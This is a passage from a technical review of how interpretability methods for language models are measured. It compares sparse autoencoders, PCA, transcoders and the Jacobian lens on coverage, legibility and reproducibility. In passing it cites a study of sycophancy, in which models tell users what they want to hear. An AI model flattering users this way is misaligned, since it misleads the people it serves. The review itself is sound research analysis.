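Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the model intact, 12.0 with the layer zeroed and 3.3 with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is 8.7/9.0, or 97%, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.3 nats and the model typically gives the right token 26% less probability. The score is high because zeroing the layer raises the loss so much that the model does worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8. Even a reconstruction that raised the loss by 0.9 nats would score 90%.

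The baseline that counts as 0% also differs between papers. Shi and colleagues note that some benchmarks set the activation to zero, while other researchers argue for replacing it with its mean, and that the two kinds of score are not comparable. If mean replacement gave a loss of 6.0 in the example, the same reconstruction would score 90% instead of 97%.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI suggested a more informative measure, which is the training compute needed to reach the same loss. When they inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula, but the resulting loss was about what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both the model and the autoencoder are now old, so this figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for current dictionaries.

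The conversion relies on a scaling law. If loss falls with training compute C as E + A · C^(−α), where E is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, then a replacement loss of Δ corresponds to a compute fraction of

[(L_intact − E) / (L_intact + Δ − E)]^(1/α).

If we assume for illustration that α = 0.15 and that the intact model's loss is 1 nat above the floor, the 0.3-nat increase in the example gives the loss of a model trained with about 17% of the original compute. A small increase in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute because the last improvements in a model take the most compute to train. But we can't tell from this conversion which abilities the reconstruction damaged, and a weaker model may not fail in the same places.

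Replacement loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token. If a reconstruction changed the probabilities of all the other tokens but not that one, the replacement loss would be zero. Researchers therefore often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), which compares the intact model's whole next-token distribution P with the distribution Q after the replacement.

### Errors of equal size can do unequal damage

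In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether autoencoder errors affect a model's predictions as random noise would. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, Gurnee replaced each activation either with its reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Neither did errors accumulating across tokens, since the ratio stayed above two when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

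For a small error e, the divergence is approximately ½ eᵀFe, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the model's output is to changes in each direction. A random error of length ε gives an average divergence of about ½ε² times the average sensitivity over all directions. If autoencoder errors cause more divergence than random errors of the same length (a ratio above 1), this suggests that they tend to lie in directions to which the output is more sensitive than average.

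Random noise may do little damage because most random directions in a 768-dimensional space have little to do with the patterns that activations normally form, and later layers may barely respond to them. An error made up of missing features would do more damage than noise simply because the features matter. Engels and colleagues found evidence for this reading, since much of the error can be predicted from the activation and random noise could not be. Gurnee's result is still a good reason not to treat the error as harmless noise.

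One response is to train the autoencoder on the model's output instead of the activation. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Braun and colleagues (2024). A standard autoencoder devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction. A version trained to preserve the model's output and its later activations devoted two. When the researchers replaced the activation's value along that direction with values from other inputs, the output barely changed, except at the first token of the text. (The exception fits the massive activations described earlier.)

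With the same number of active latents, training on the output cut the rise in loss by more than half. But when Braun and colleagues trained on the output alone, without matching later activations, different runs learned different latents. The reconstructions also produced the right output through different computations in the model. So a low replacement loss does not guarantee that the components are the ones the model uses.

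### Less variance, better predictions

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, found the two kinds of coverage moving in opposite directions. Most of what the residual stream holds at one layer is still there several layers later, so separately trained autoencoders learn much of the same information again. ReSAE first fits a linear map that predicts a later activation from an earlier one, and then trains the later autoencoder only on what the map misses:

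r = h_later − (A · h_earlier + c).

To rebuild the later activation, it applies the same map to the rebuilt earlier activation and adds the autoencoder's reconstruction of r.

On layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, ordinary autoencoders explained 82–90% of the variance, depending on how many latents were active, and ReSAE explained 78–86%. But when Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers at once, giving each autoencoder activations from the intact model, ReSAE had the lower loss at every setting. With 320 active latents per layer, its loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

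The comparison isn't quite even, because ReSAE builds its reconstruction at layer 18 from the latents of all four layers, up to four times as many as the ordinary autoencoder uses there. The loss in this test depends only on that reconstruction, since the replacement at layer 18 overwrites everything that the earlier replacements did. In a more realistic test, each autoencoder received activations that the earlier replacements had already altered. ReSAE then did better with 160 or 320 active latents, but ordinary autoencoders did better at the sparsest settings. The ReSAE results clearly show that explained variance can rank two methods in the wrong order, but they are weaker evidence that ReSAE is generally the better method.

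### Structure that the model never uses

PCA and standard autoencoders don't take into account what happens after the layer they decompose. If two networks have the same weights up to some layer and different weights afterwards, their activations at that layer are identical on the same inputs. PCA therefore returns the same components for both, and so does an autoencoder trained in the same way. But the two networks may use those activations for quite different things, and no method based only on the activations can identify which parts each network uses.

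Some of the structure in activations comes from the data. If the values of two input variables always lie on a complicated curve, the activations will trace a version of that curve even when the model processes the variables independently. A dictionary may then assign a latent to each stretch of the curve, and a reader may conclude that the model uses the curve in its computation.

Other structure is a by-product of the computation. In the |x| example, a dictionary with one latent per neuron reconstructs every activation perfectly with a single active latent. The latents are easy to label as "x is positive" and "x is negative". But the next layer adds the two neurons' activations together without using the sign. PCA's largest component also represents x with its sign, so both methods highlight information that the next layer discards.

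Sparsity can mislead in another way. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles. A dictionary with one latent for each of the four combinations needs one active latent per object, while a dictionary with separate latents for colour and shape needs two. The sparsity rule therefore favours the combined latents, even if later layers read colour and shape separately.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. "Red square" is still a correct and useful description of the model's input, and adding the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of red. Researchers can also change a latent and see whether the output changes. But this defence applies equally to raw neurons, which contain all the same information. If a researcher has to study the later layers to see how the pieces are put back together, the decomposition has left much of the computation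 unexplained.

The proposed remedy is to include the later layers in the decomposition, most simply through gradients. The gradient g of an output with respect to the activation gives the direction in which a tiny change would raise that output fastest. A researcher can collect gradients over many inputs and find the leading eigenvectors of E[ggᵀ], as PCA does with the covariance matrix. In the |x| example, the gradient is (1, 1) for every input, so one gradient is enough to identify the direction the next layer uses. This is harder in real models, because their gradients change with the context and describe only the effects of small changes.

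### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic applied the gradient idea to large language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds one direction for each vocabulary token. On average, this direction makes the model more likely to say that token now or later.

The model's prediction comes from its final-layer activation, which it multiplies by a fixed matrix W_U to get a score for each token. A small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t therefore affects the output through the final activations at t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of these first-order effects, and the lens averages it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

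J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector for one token. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ, applies the model's usual normalisation and W_U, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer.

Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from how one prompt uses a concept. It also discards information, because a direction that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half has an average effect of zero.

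A typical vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors may span the whole space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by sparsity, as the set of all non-negative combinations of at most k lens vectors. They usually set k at 25 or less, because beyond about 25 an extra lens vector typically improves the reconstruction no more than a random direction does. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to it. The lens vectors resemble a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that their directions come from their effect on the output and each is already labeled with a token.

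This dictionary reconstructs activations very poorly. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of activation variance, after subtracting what an equally large set of random directions would explain.

### A small share of the variance with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues tested what that small component does, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then used 16 lens vectors to split the resulting vector into its J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance.

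They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the concept it had chosen with another from the same category, for example replacing soccer with rugby. They counted a swap as successful if the new concept was among the model's five most likely outputs.

| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% |
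| The J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remainder, with about 93% of the variance | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, which prevented later layers from writing the new concept back into them.

Two features of the design favour the J-space. First, the researchers rescaled every change to the same length. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so rescaling strengthened it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The experiment therefore compares the effects of equal-sized changes and doesn't show what share of the effect each part has at its natural size. Second, the test is partly circular, because the lens selects directions that make the model say a word and the test checks whether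 the model says it.

A second experiment is less open to the objection of circularity. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer "spider" without outputting it. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. To avoid using the lens to choose the directions, Gurnee and colleagues then averaged activations over prompts that implied the same hidden concept in different ways, and split each average into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part produced the new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the lens coordinates were held fixed.

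This result is less lopsided than the first because of the 28%, but it is better evidence. Much of a reasoning step that the model never writes out is carried by a part of the activation that PCA or an autoencoder could drop with little loss of variance.

### What the J-space does not carry

The other 90% of the variance also contributes to the computation. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The model evidently used another representation of the language for these last two tasks.

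An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result. Models can break lines at a consistent width, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. During this task, number words were almost absent from the lens, and swapping them did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, number words appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer.

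The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a band of layers. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. It became much worse on translation, summarisation and writing sonnets, and accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the most severe version of the removal. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space as necessary for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing, though they concede that they cannot predict in advance which tasks will need it.

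A reconstruction could have a modest replacement loss and still remove most of the model's ability to answer two-step questions. Most tokens in ordinary text don't need several steps of silent inference, so a loss averaged over them gives such inference little weight. Removing the J-space directions, for example, usually changed the next-token prediction far less on ordinary text than on two-step questions.

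Nobody seems to have checked whether autoencoders preserve the J-space component of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that a small fraction of latents point along J-space directions, but Shi and colleagues observe that comparing directions doesn't show whether the reconstruction of a given activation keeps its J-space component. An autoencoder that leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained could in principle lose that component entirely.

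### Objections to the lens

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results but regards the J-space as only a rough approximation to it, because many concepts have no single-token name and averaged gradients are noisy. He expects the noise to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them.

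Nanda also considers a simpler explanation of the two-step results. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine "Frenchness" with "capital city" and never represent France as a separate step. Swapping France for China would then change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against this, because swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. But when Nanda and two collaborators repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to need a separate step. The multilingual tests replicated, the verbal report test showed a weak positive effect, and the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

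The J-lens did even worse on much smaller models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This counts against the claim that the J-lens is generally the better readout. It is weaker evidence about the swaps in Claude, since GPT-2 may be too small to do much multi-step reasoning.

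The most direct counterexample is a decision that seems to bypass the J-space. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models suggested answers from outside sources, such as a calculator reporting 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Models often adopted answers that they correctly rejected when asked to check them. On one set of logic problems, they did so 93–100% of the time. In a Llama model, the J-space contained what the model could say about the suggestion, but the internal state that determined whether the model adopted it lay entirely outside the J-space. Kawada and Kellis found the same separation in Qwen.

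The J-space may also lack information about how concepts relate. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space encodes such roles. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) found that interventions in the J-space had no effect on which concept the model assigned to which role, but the same directions did shift two of three models' statements about roles.

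In contrast to these results, *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) reports that the J-space transfers an effect from one run of a model to another better than subspaces taken from autoencoders, output gradients or random directions. Overall, the evidence supports the limited conclusion that a small part of the variance can account for a large part of some computations, but that part differs between computations, and the J-lens finds it only for some of them.

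### Scoring a traced circuit

Swapping a concept tests one step in a computation. Circuit tracing tries to follow the whole route from prompt to output, and it has its own measures of coverage. The usual tool is the transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input by way of sparse latents. If latent i has activation zᵢ and output direction dᵢ, and a later latent j reads the residual stream through the weights uⱼ, then i contributes

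zᵢ (dᵢ · uⱼ)

directly to the input of j. Drawing an arrow for each such contribution produces an attribution graph.

In the version that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, which Shi and colleagues describe, transcoders replace all the MLPs. The researchers fix the attention patterns at their values on the prompt and add error nodes for whatever the transcoders miss. With the error nodes included, the substitute model matches the original exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoders are. It is therefore more useful to measure how much of the output depends on the error nodes.

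The researchers measure this with two scores. They first rescale the arrows into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through latents, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is the share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

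Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, and the latent has a weight of 0.8 and a share of 0.5, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.8), or 67%. Completeness is higher because it counts the steps that latents explain even when they don't explain the whole route from the prompt to the output. Both scores take the attention patterns as given, so a graph can score well without explaining why the model attended to the tokens it did.

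Error nodes can matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues report a study by Marks and colleagues (2025) on how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits of about 100 autoencoder latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The latent circuits were much more legible, but they also included the reconstruction errors as nodes, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted accounted for only 21% of the behaviour.

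## Are sparse components easier to interpret than principal components?

Sparse components are easier to interpret by the usual measure. Autoencoder latents scored well above principal components when researchers first compared the two, although there was almost no difference in the model's last layer. However, the measure suits components that are inactive most of the time, and it often gives latents from untrained networks about the same scores as latents from trained ones. Training an autoencoder twice also produces noticeably different latents, whereas PCA always returns the same components for the same data.

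### Scoring a component automatically

A dictionary can have millions of latents, so researchers use language models to label them. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had developed. It has four steps:

1. **Collect examples.** They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the component's activation on every token and rescaled it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
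2. **Write a description.** They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, along with the numbers, and asked it to explain when the component is active.
3. **Predict.** GPT-3.5 received the description and predicted the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five that activate the component strongly and five chosen at random.
4. **Score.** They correlated the predictions with the actual activations.

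Even good scores are well below 1. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

Most later work uses yes-or-no tests, which take less compute. In detection scoring, the judge reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the component. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the component. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses detection and reports the judge's accuracy.

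These tests can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a latent is active only in passages about insulin, one passage in a thousand, but its description is "medical text", which fits 20 in a thousand. In a test with 50 active and 50 random passages, the judge accepts all the active ones and about one of the others, so it is 99% accurate. On ordinary text, only one in 20 of the passages the judge accepts would activate the latent.

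In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) asked another Claude model to rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activates a latent from Claude 3 Sonnet fits the latent's description. This test doesn't detect when a latent fails to respond to text that fits its description. A latent that responded to only a tenth of all mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge could still get full marks, because the model rated only text that activated the latent. The researchers also chose latents with straightforward meanings, so the ratings don't describe a typical latent.

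Scores also depend on which language models do the judging. Delisle and Tan scored the 100 most important latents of a Pythia-1.4B autoencoder with two language models, one to write the descriptions and one to test them. The average score was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.67 when the models swapped roles. The usual tests also cover only the text that activates a component, not the component's effect on the model's output.

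### The original comparison

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 components per method for interpretability in the residual stream of Pythia-70M. The sparse dictionary latents scored far above principal components, raw coordinates and random directions in the early layers. Independent component analysis (ICA) was the best of the alternatives. The raw coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected in a space whose axes have no special status. Inside the MLPs, many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never became active.

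The latents' lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent components, and in layer 5, the last, they were barely better than any alternative. Autoencoders may work less well in late layers, but the scoring method may also underrate late components, which are often best described by their effect on the model's next-token prediction. For example, one latent in the last layer raises the probability of a closing parenthesis, and a judge that sees only the preceding text may not recognise the pattern.

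The advantage seems to come from the components being rarely active. Scores rose slightly with how heavy-tailed a component's activations were. ICA favours such components, which may be why it came second. Having more directions than dimensions doesn't explain the advantage. Dictionaries smaller than the residual stream reconstruct less, but their latents had about the same average scores as those of larger dictionaries.

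### The tradeoff in one figure

Cunningham and colleagues then tested how many components they had to change to alter an answer. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They also ran an altered sentence in which "Vanessa" replaced "Bob". At layer 11, they moved the activations of the original sentence towards those of the altered one, a few components at a time:

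x′ = x + Σ_{j in F} (c*ⱼ − cⱼ) vⱼ.

Here cⱼ and c*ⱼ are the coefficients of component j on the original and altered sentences, vⱼ is its direction, and F is the set of changed components. An algorithm chose the order of the changes by looking for the component that would bring the model's predictions closest to those for the altered sentence. KL divergence measured the remaining difference.

Their figure plots this difference against the number of components changed. The sparse dictionaries reached a given match with fewer changed components and a smaller total edit than PCA. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But the best match a dictionary could reach got worse as the dictionary got sparser.

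The equation explains why. If F contains every principal component, the sum equals x* − x, where x* is the activation for the altered sentence. The edit therefore turns x into x* exactly, and the model's predictions match perfectly. If F contains every latent in a dictionary, the result is

x′ = x* + (e − e*),

where e and e* are the reconstruction errors on the two sentences. Whatever distinguishes the sentences but is missing from the dictionary stays unchanged, and no number of latents can remove it.

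One plot therefore shows the whole tradeoff. The dictionary does better on the left side, which shows how few components a reader would have to understand to account for the change of name. PCA does better on the right, where the plot shows how much of the change the components cover together. The experiment doesn't show that the few latents involved have clear meanings, because researchers can patch a component without knowing what it means. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar tradeoff across more than 200 autoencoders. Having fewer active latents often helped interpretability, but reconstructions were better with more.

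### Is the scoring fair to PCA?

A principal component has a nonzero value on almost every token, and its large positive and large negative values may both be meaningful. The scoring procedure was designed for units that are inactive on most tokens and meaningful at only one end of their range.

The examples a describer chooses cover a larger share of a sparse latent's activations than of a principal component's. The 50,000 fragments contain 3.2 million tokens, so a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 has about 320 activations among them. The top 20 fragments include at least 20 of these, or 6%. A principal component is positive on perhaps half the tokens, and 20 fragments contain less than 0.1% of those, so the describer gets examples of only the component's most extreme behaviour.

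A description can perfectly identify the tokens where a principal component scores highest and still predict its scores poorly. If the scores follow a bell curve, a description that picks out exactly the tokens more than two standard deviations above the mean has a correlation of only 0.36 with the scores on random text. The correlation rises to 0.52 if negative scores count as zero. For a latent that is either off or on at a fixed strength, a description could reach a correlation of 1.

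Part of this penalty is deserved, since a reader who understands only the extremes can't say what an intermediate score means. But the procedure never includes a description of both ends, such as "formal when positive, casual when negative". Cunningham and colleagues describe a PCA direction as active on one side only, and the choice of which end to describe is arbitrary because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

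They rescored everything on random fragments alone, which lowered all the scores but left the latents ahead, especially in early layers. They also scored versions of PCA and ICA that kept only the strongest few components on each token, as many as a dictionary typically uses. This closed only a small part of the gap, so most of the difference can't be explained by principal components always being active. However, this check still doesn't describe the positive and negative ends of each component separately.

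*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating facts inside models, notes that there is no easy way to tell what a principal component encodes. Nobody seems to have published an automated score for language-model PCA that describes both ends of each component. The closest work is *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear. It lists the vocabulary tokens that each end of the top ten components promotes in three models. The positive ends were coherent, with words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "formally". But the negative ends mixed words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "truly", with unrelated fragments of computer code, so describing both ends would have helped only partly.

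Studies outside language models have used measures that are fairer to PCA. *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (2025) correlated components of a galaxy-image model with human labels and ignored the sign, which credits a component for both ends of its range. The first principal component reached a correlation of about 0.87 and separated smooth galaxies from those with discs or other visible structure. The other components matched the labels much less well than the sparse latents did. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026), which decomposes vectors that summarise customers' behaviour, a sparse autoencoder also beat PCA when both had the same average number of active components. On one measure, ICA came close to the autoencoder and tied with it in places. The latents' lead is therefore probably real, but its size on language models is uncertain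 because the standard score exaggerates it.

### High scores from random weights

A high score is less reassuring because an untrained network can produce one too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, fuzzing scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

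One possible explanation is that a network with random weights still starts from a consistent vector for each token, and its layers can preserve enough of that information for an autoencoder to find latents for particular words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activated each latent. In random networks, the latents usually responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained network they responded to a wider range in later layers, a difference the score doesn't reflect.

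The comparison with PCA still stands, because Cunningham and colleagues took both kinds of component from the same trained model. But this result may explain why the latents' lead was largest in early layers, where a token's identity probably makes up more of the activation. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing new in trained models. The scores did separate trained from random networks in some earlier work on one-layer transformers, and the gap was wider in Heap and colleagues' smaller models.

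In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. Their main tests used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One version froze the latents' directions at random values, another let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point, and a third froze the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. They scored descriptions by detection, using 50 active and 50 inactive passages per latent.

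The version with limited movement scored about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Its reconstructions explained 79% of the variance, close to the trained version's 85%. Some of its latents represented fairly abstract ideas, such as expressions about future deadlines.

The directions in this version are only partly random, however. Each could turn by up to 37 degrees, because it had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore end with a cosine of up to 0.6 to it. The versions with fully frozen parts were clearly worse at reconstruction, at 58% and 60%.

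The frozen encoder is the strictest test of legibility, because the score depends on when a latent is active and only this version fixes that in advance, apart from a learned threshold. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7 despite their random activation patterns, so a handful of well-described latents is weak evidence of learning. Trained autoencoders achieve a far higher share. If only the directions are frozen, the encoder can still learn sensible activation patterns, so a high score is less surprising.

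Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. Their experiment with known directions, described earlier, supports this view. Three of the four autoencoder types they tested recovered only 7–9% of the directions, but the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore match the true features, but we can't tell whether it has from its reconstruction or its descriptions.

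### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If a dictionary listed the model's own features, a second training run should produce mostly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Autoencoders with about 33,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of them. Those with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents had no match in any other run.

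Many of the unshared latents were legible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, yet the second run had no equivalent. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a legible latent won't necessarily appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

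Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a more favourable result. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, though most latents returned either in nearly every run or in almost none. Their matching rule is looser, since it compares only decoder directions and lets several latents share one match, and their dictionaries are smaller. Both differences raise the overlap.

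Stable and unstable latents differ in content. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while phrases were mentioned in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. The stable group had 4.5 times as many perfect automated scores. Stable latents also affect the model more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because stable latents are active more often, and removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and next-token loss.

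Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found a weak tendency for important latents to be more reproducible, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. Their finding that the most important latents are the least reproducible seems to contradict this, but one dominant direction causes that failure, which is concentrated at the very top of the importance ranking.

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable latents divide the same region of the activation space differently in each run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked nearly as well in another. This supports a shared region, but the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, and any two subspaces that large must overlap considerably. Even if the explanation is right, a person who labels the individual latents gets different labels from each run.

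Paulo and Belrose found more shared latents with an L1 penalty than with TopK, although Karvonen and colleagues found that the standard L1 design preserved the model's predictions worst of the seven types they tested. More training data also raises the overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, 2% of latents matched the larger run after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Automated interpretability scores didn't rise consistently with the amount of data and sometimes fell, so they don't show that most of the latents would change with more training data.

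Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. Stability and coverage therefore need not conflict, at least on GPT-2, but the method requires many training runs.

Reports of high reproducibility should be read with some caution. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that one autoencoder variant appeared stable because every run was given the same starting directions. Matching directions may also be too weak a test because, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries can look fairly stable while the coefficients they assign to an input change from run to run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking whether removing either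 of two matched latents has the same effect on the model's output.

### How reproducible are principal components?

Principal components are more reproducible than sparse dictionary latents because PCA has no random starting point. Barez and colleagues call PCA fast, stable and scalable.

A new sample of text is a harder test than a second run on the same data. If the activations are independent and follow a multidimensional bell curve, the sample version of component k contains some of component j. The expected square of this contamination is approximately

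λₖλⱼ / [n(λₖ − λⱼ)²],

where the λ's are the variances along the two components and n is the number of activations. For two components whose variances differ by 1%, a sample of 50,000 gives a typical contamination of 0.45, so the two directions are thoroughly mixed. With five million activations it falls to 0.045. A component with much more variance than its neighbours is stable even in a small sample.

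Because GPT-2's residual stream has 768 components, many of the later ones must have nearly the same variance as their neighbours. These components are somewhat like Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents, because the space a group of them spans can be reproducible even when the individual directions are not. More text of the same kind reduces this problem for PCA, but a different kind of text gives a different covariance matrix, which can change even the leading components.

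Reproducibility is also weak evidence that a component is meaningful. The raw coordinates of the residual stream are perfectly reproducible, but they were no easier to interpret than random directions.

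## Which measurements capture coverage and legibility together?

No measurement in common use captures both coverage and legibility well. The standard one plots reconstruction against L0, the average number of active components, on the assumption that fewer active components are easier to understand. Counting bits instead of components puts PCA and sparse dictionaries on the same scale, but a short code can still be hard to understand. The most direct approach is to rebuild the activations using only the written descriptions of the components, which researchers have barely tried.

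### The sparsity–reconstruction curve

To compare two autoencoder designs, researchers train each at several levels of sparsity and plot the reconstruction error, or the replacement loss, against L0. Each curve falls as L0 rises, and the design with the lower curve reconstructs better for the same number of active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used such curves to argue for TopK over the standard ReLU design.

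Researchers use L0 in place of legibility because legibility is hard to optimise. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression* that ratings by people or language models are slow to collect and provide no gradient to train on. The substitution is reasonable up to a point, since rarely active components tend to get better descriptions.

The curve fails completely as a measure if the dictionary can be of unlimited size. Such a dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct any activation perfectly with one active latent. No dictionary could have a better curve, but this one would only be a list of activations. Nobody will train one, because if activations pointed equally in all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, even leaving 14% unexplained with one active latent would take more than 10³⁰⁰ latents. But any step toward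 such a dictionary would still improve the curve.

A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to autoencoders for GPT-4 shows the size of the effect. With 32 active latents, it gives an unexplained share of about 36% for a million latents and 30% for 16 million. The larger dictionary therefore looks better at the same L0. They warn that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair because a choice among more latents carries more information.

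### Counting bits

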